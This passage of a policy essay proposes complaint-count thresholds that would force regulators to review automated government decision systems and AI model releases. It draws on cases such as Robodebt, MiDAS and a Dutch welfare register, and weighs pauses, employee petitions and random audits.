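*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a body that advises US federal agencies on procedure, suggests counting successful appeals instead. Once there were enough of them, the agency would have to review its original risk assessment, but this report doesn't give a number either. A successful appeal is better evidence than a complaint because somebody has checked it, but it takes longer. An agency can also prevent one by conceding the case, as Australian officials did over one Robodebt debt, so the count would have to include conceded cases.

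For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design about a French algorithm that flags benefit claimants for possible fraud. The experts thought people could change a system more effectively by contesting it together, but that EU law had not explored this enough. One feared that institutions that handled challenges properly would be "submerged by requests". Schmude and colleagues recommend public deliberation about a system's design, more direct oversight by the people subject to its decisions, and ways to challenge it outside court. They recruited the experts partly through their own networks, so the study is better evidence of what some specialists think than of what works.

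*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* draws on 43 real disputes. Organisations resisted by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting who could challenge them, defending the algorithm, keeping it secret, or making small concessions while delaying the rest. The paper recommends complaint templates, platforms for reporting harm, and continued pressure after a win. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends short published deadlines and a way to petition for changes to the rules, with a duty to respond. Neither work proposes a threshold for triggering review, so a legislature would have to work one out from complaint rates.

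### Notice and a public register

The procedure starts with the refusal letter, which should state that software helped make the decision, what income figure it used, and where the claimant can complain. The agency has to send the letter anyway, so adding this information costs little. A general notice on the agency's website would be cheaper, but few people would look for it.

A public register of AI systems would help charities and journalists more than individual claimants. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the register of a Dutch city with 18 systems in use. It focuses on Avola, a program that applies the rules of welfare law to help caseworkers decide who qualifies. The study's eight participants came from the city government, ombudsman offices and civil society groups.

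The register's entry for Avola confirmed that the city had assessed the system's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but gave no findings. Civil society staff couldn't tell whether the assessments covered the current version. The city let the researchers read the rights assessment, which included a question about how officials measured errors. The officials had answered that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached".

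A more useful entry would include the assessments themselves, the number of decisions and refusals, and the measured error rate. It would also name the supplier and version, so a regulator could combine complaints about the same product from several agencies. Releasing these details only on request would save the agency work, but civil society staff in the study thought most citizens would find freedom-of-information requests too difficult.

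### Counting similar complaints

In the Dutch city, a complaint goes to the caseworker who handled the case. De Troya and colleagues think it is possible that nobody analyses the complaints together. If so, 100 people could report the same mistake to 50 caseworkers, and each caseworker would see it only twice.

A shared channel would prevent this. The claimant would enter a code from the refusal letter, choose a description such as "wrong income", and add details. The website would then show how many people had reported the same problem with the same software in the past year. As *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* points out, people who are harmed often can't tell whether their case is isolated. A public count would have shown British subpostmasters that others were also having problems with Horizon.

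Showing the count could discourage the first few complainants, because the number would be low. The website could hide the count until ten people had reported the problem, but those ten would have to complain without knowing about one another.

Someone also has to decide which complaints are similar. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) groups incidents by cause: technical faults, the system's capabilities, or the context of use. Claimants rarely know the cause, so it would be easier to group complaints by what went wrong for the claimant and let staff merge categories later. Software could sort free-text complaints instead and might detect an unfamiliar fault sooner. But bad sorting could split complaints about one fault into groups too small to reach the threshold.

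The website should show complaints per 1,000 decisions as well as the total. If the agency handled twice as many claims, complaints would probably double even if the software hadn't changed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) similarly warns that rising numbers of AI incidents can reflect wider use or more media interest instead of greater danger.

Dai and colleagues describe three possible operators for a reporting scheme: the organisation that runs the AI system, an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, or an outside body. The benefits agency could run the scheme most cheaply because it has the records, but it has a reason to keep the number of reports low, and Australia's benefits department failed to record many of the complaints it received. An outside body would therefore be worth the extra expense, though it would need regular data from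 the agency.

Pooling also partly addresses the concern about too many requests, because 1,000 similar complaints would lead to one review of the system. However, claimants could still bring their own appeals.

### From the threshold to a published finding

Once the count reaches the threshold, an independent screening body would use the codes to confirm that the complainants are real. It would then compare a random sample of 20 complaints with the agency's records. It would have two weeks and consider only whether there is a serious possibility of error. Skipping the screening would save two weeks but lead to more reviews of systems that work properly.

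The regulator would then have three months to publish a finding, with one extension if it gave its reasons publicly. A longer deadline would allow a more careful review, but each extra month could mean another 250 wrong refusals. If the regulator missed the deadline, any complainant could ask a court to order a finding. This follows Abiri's advice that silence shouldn't count as a refusal.

The regulator can't do much without access to the system. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes a dispute in Idaho in which the state claimed its formula for setting people's Medicaid budgets was a trade secret. The claimants argued instead that they had been denied a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. The state still hadn't fully introduced the replacement by 2026.

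For each refusal, the agency should have to log the data the software used, the software's version and recommendation, and any change an official made. The regulator should get the results of tests the agency ran before introducing the software, and should be able to run the software. For example, the regulator could rerun 100 refused claims with income figures from payslips in place of the ones the software used, and count how many are approved.

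Publishing the source code instead would not explain a decision without the claimant's data, which the agency can't publish. Relying on the agency's own summary would be cheaper, but Robodebt is a warning against relying on officials' accounts. The Dutch ombudsmen could end up in roughly that position. The city's assessment mentioned "legal tests" of Avola without describing them. The agency's contract with its supplier would have to guarantee the regulator's access, which may raise the price.

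The finding should address each fault the complainants alleged, as Maine's highest court required in a case about the safety of smart meters. A confidential report would protect the agency's reputation and perhaps get more cooperation from officials, but other claimants would never learn of the fault. The regulator could withhold details that would help people commit fraud.

### People who never complained

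If 1,000 claimants signed and the system had wronged 3,000 people, at least 2,000 of them would have a good claim they had never made. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest that one representative challenge could make an agency redo its decisions for a whole group. The benefits agency could do this because it has everyone's records.

It could instead write to the refused claimants and invite them to apply again. That would be cheap, but if people responded at the 11.5% rate at which Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appeal denials, only about 345 of the 3,000 would get their money. If 5,000 of the 20,000 refusals involved irregular income and each cost $100 to recheck, rechecking them all would cost $500,000, or about $167 for each of the 3,000 people wronged.

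Rechecking could also show that the software had overpaid some people. If the agency demanded that money back, claimants would have a reason not to sign the next petition. The law could bar the agency from recovering overpayments that the software caused, unless the person had given false information.

The regulator should test another sample of refusals six months later. In an Arkansas dispute, the state restored people's home-care benefits but resisted an audit of the algorithm that had cut them. A second check would cost little compared with another petition.

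### Should the system keep running during the review?

The agency decides about 50,000 claims in three months. At the usual rates, it approves 45,000 and refuses 5,000, and 750 of those refusals are wrong. For simplicity, we assume that every approval is correct and that an official can decide 200 claims a month.

| During a three-month review | Wrong refusals | Claims delayed | Officials needed |
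|---|---|---|---|
| The system keeps running | 750 | None | None |
| The agency stops all decisions | None until decisions resume | 50,000, by six weeks on average | None |
| Officials decide every claim | Depends on the officials | Few, if enough officials are available | 84 |
| Officials check every refusal | 150, if they catch 80% of the errors | 5,000, by a few days | 9 |

Stopping all decisions would be the worst choice here. The 45,750 people entitled to money would wait six weeks on average, or about 68,600 months in total. If the system kept running and the agency paid the 750 wrongly refused people at the end of the review, those people would wait about 1,100 months in total. They would wait just as long during a pause, so the pause would mainly spare them a refusal letter. That has some value, because people who are refused may give up or borrow money.

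Moving every claim to officials would avoid the delay only if the agency still had enough officials to handle them. If it could find only nine, about 44,600 claims would be waiting after three months. Officials also make mistakes, and they may not make fewer than the software.

The benefits agency's best option is to let the software approve claims and have officials check each refusal before it becomes final. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for job applications, in which a second program flags suspicious rejections for a person to review first. Nine officials at $5,000 a month each would cost $135,000 over three months, or $225 per wrong refusal prevented if they prevented 600.

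The weakest assumption is that officials would catch 80% of the errors. Avola's caseworkers formally have the final say, but quality-control staff check whether they had good reason to depart from its recommendation, and time pressure may discourage them from disagreeing. If officials at the benefits agency caught only 20% of the errors, the cost per error prevented would rise to $900. They would probably catch more if they worked from the claimant's own documents and saw the software's answer only afterwards.

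The agency could also pay every refused claimant provisionally until the review ended. At $500 a month, about $560,000 would go to people entitled to it and $3.2 million to people who weren't. Recovering the $3.2 million would create thousands of debts, as happened in the Dutch childcare scandal, so provisional payments make more sense for people who would otherwise lose their homes.

The comparison changes when a system takes something away or makes accusations. Let p be the share of its decisions that are wrong, h the harm of a wrong decision and d the harm of delaying a correct one. If a pause stops wrong decisions and only delays correct ones, it is worthwhile when:

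p × h > (1 − p) × d

In the benefits system, 1.5% of all decisions are wrong, so stopping all decisions makes sense only if a wrong refusal does about 66 times as much harm as a delay. Among refusals alone, 15% are wrong, and delaying a correct refusal does little harm because someone who isn't entitled to money loses little by hearing so later. Holding back only refusals for a check is therefore much easier to justify.

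Michigan's MiDAS system is at the other extreme, since 93% of the automated fraud findings the agency reviewed were wrong. At that rate, a three-month pause would have spared about 5,400 people a false accusation and delayed about 400 correct ones. A regulator should have stopped those findings as soon as it saw figures like these, without waiting for the full review.

At first, the regulator won't know p. It can't estimate p from the complaints, because people with a grievance are more likely to complain. But in the first two weeks it could check 100 refusals chosen at random. If 15 were wrong, p would probably be between about 9% and 23%, which is precise enough for a temporary decision. The regulator should make that decision separately from the count of signatures, publish its reasons, and revisit the decision if new evidence appears.

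Pausing is also much easier if the agency has prepared for it. Karanicolas warns that suddenly switching off a system that an agency relies on can be highly disruptive, and recommends planning for a system's retirement before introducing it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* found that four disputes ended within a year partly because the organisations had cheap alternatives. One dispute was over Britain's 2020 exam-grading algorithm, which the government replaced with teachers' assessments. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) cites a child-welfare risk algorithm that Los Angeles County suspended after concerns about bias and accuracy. A law could require every agency to keep enough trained staff to check refusals by hand, though that would use up some of the money that automation was supposed to save.

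### When a developer releases a model

When a developer releases an AI model, there is no list of refused claimants, and the people the model harms may not be users. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. The people in those images could be harmed without having a Grok account. The paper also cites OpenAI's figure of about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them may not have recognised that they had a problem to report.

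Existing rules don't add up small harms like these. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, is framed around "a single incident" and has no provision for combining reports. After a model is released, a regulator could run the same kind of complaint channel as for benefits, open to anyone harmed. The threshold would have to be a fixed number rather than a percentage, since nobody knows how many people a model affects.

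The regulator could also look for patterns without waiting for complaints. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Accounts of using it for therapy or companionship seemed to become much more common there after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. An observer could have noticed the change almost as it happened, but no one could tell from the posts how widespread such use was or whether the model had caused the increase.

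Before a developer releases a model, the public has nothing to report. Employees are probably the best group to make eligible at that stage because they can see the test results. Suppose 200 people at a developer test its models for dangerous abilities or work on safeguards. A threshold of 5% would let ten of them require a regulator to examine the evidence. If the law instead counted all 5,000 staff, the threshold would be 250 people, which is more than the number who do this work.

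Employees have already tried to influence AI companies by protesting. Google staff helped end the company's work on Project Maven, an American military contract, but failed to stop Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government that doesn't let Google withdraw its services. Both disputes were about customers rather than releases. They suggest that staff have influence mainly when the company is free to change its decision. A trigger would let them turn to a regulator when the company isn't willing to.

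Employees may fear for their jobs, and many own shares that could gain value from a release. They would need a way to sign confidentially, as British employees can when they ask to be consulted. A company could also shrink the eligible group by moving critics to other teams. The law could prevent this by making everyone who had access to the test results in the past year eligible, including contractors.

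Outside experts, such as the EU's scientific panel, have less to lose but depend on the developer for information. Other regulators have legal powers and staff, but a formal request from one authority to another could take too long if the release is next week. Letting any one of the three groups start a review would reduce the risk that a danger goes unexamined, but it would also lead to more false alarms.

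Whether to delay the release depends on whether the developer can undo it. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't recall the copies. A two-week wait before publishing weights would be reasonable if enough safety staff asked for a review. Users would get the model two weeks later and a competitor might release first, so the law should allow only one delay per model unless new evidence emerged.

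### Would random audits do the same job?

A regulator could skip the petitions and inspect a random sample of decisions from every system. This would work very well for the benefits agency, because about 15 in a sample of 100 refusals would be wrong, and the chance of finding none would be practically zero. The audit would cost $10,000 at $100 a case. It would work even if claimants didn't know about the software or were afraid to complain, and no company could influence the result by hiring people to sign petitions.

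This is a strong objection. A regulator that can afford to audit a large system every year should do so, and a petition would then seldom be the first sign of a common fault.

But random audits often miss rare faults. If a fault affected only 50 of the 20,000 refusals, a sample of 100 would have a 22% chance of including at least one of them. Complaints would do better only if many of the 50 people affected complained. If 20 of them reported the same unusual mistake, the shared channel would probably reveal the fault.

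An audit can also repeat the mistake it is meant to find. An auditor who recalculated a claim from the same averaged income would get the same answer as the software, and would need the claimant's payslips to see the error. In Arkansas, according to Karanicolas, patients noticed mistakes in an algorithm's decisions about their care while officials and the algorithm's designers insisted that it was working as intended. An audit for racial or sex bias would miss a fault that affects people with irregular hours, unless someone had told the auditor to check for it.

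Auditing 1,000 AI systems every year at $10,000 each would cost $10 million annually. If the regulator could afford only 50 audits a year and chose systems at random, each system would have a 5% annual chance of being audited, and a badly faulty one could run for a decade unnoticed. Complaints would help the regulator choose which systems to examine first.

Random audits and mandatory triggers would work better together. Audits would show how many complaints a sound system normally attracts, and the regulator could use that figure to set the threshold for a triggered review. But a regulator under pressure can postpone its audits, and claimants usually have no right to insist on one. A mandatory trigger would give them that right.
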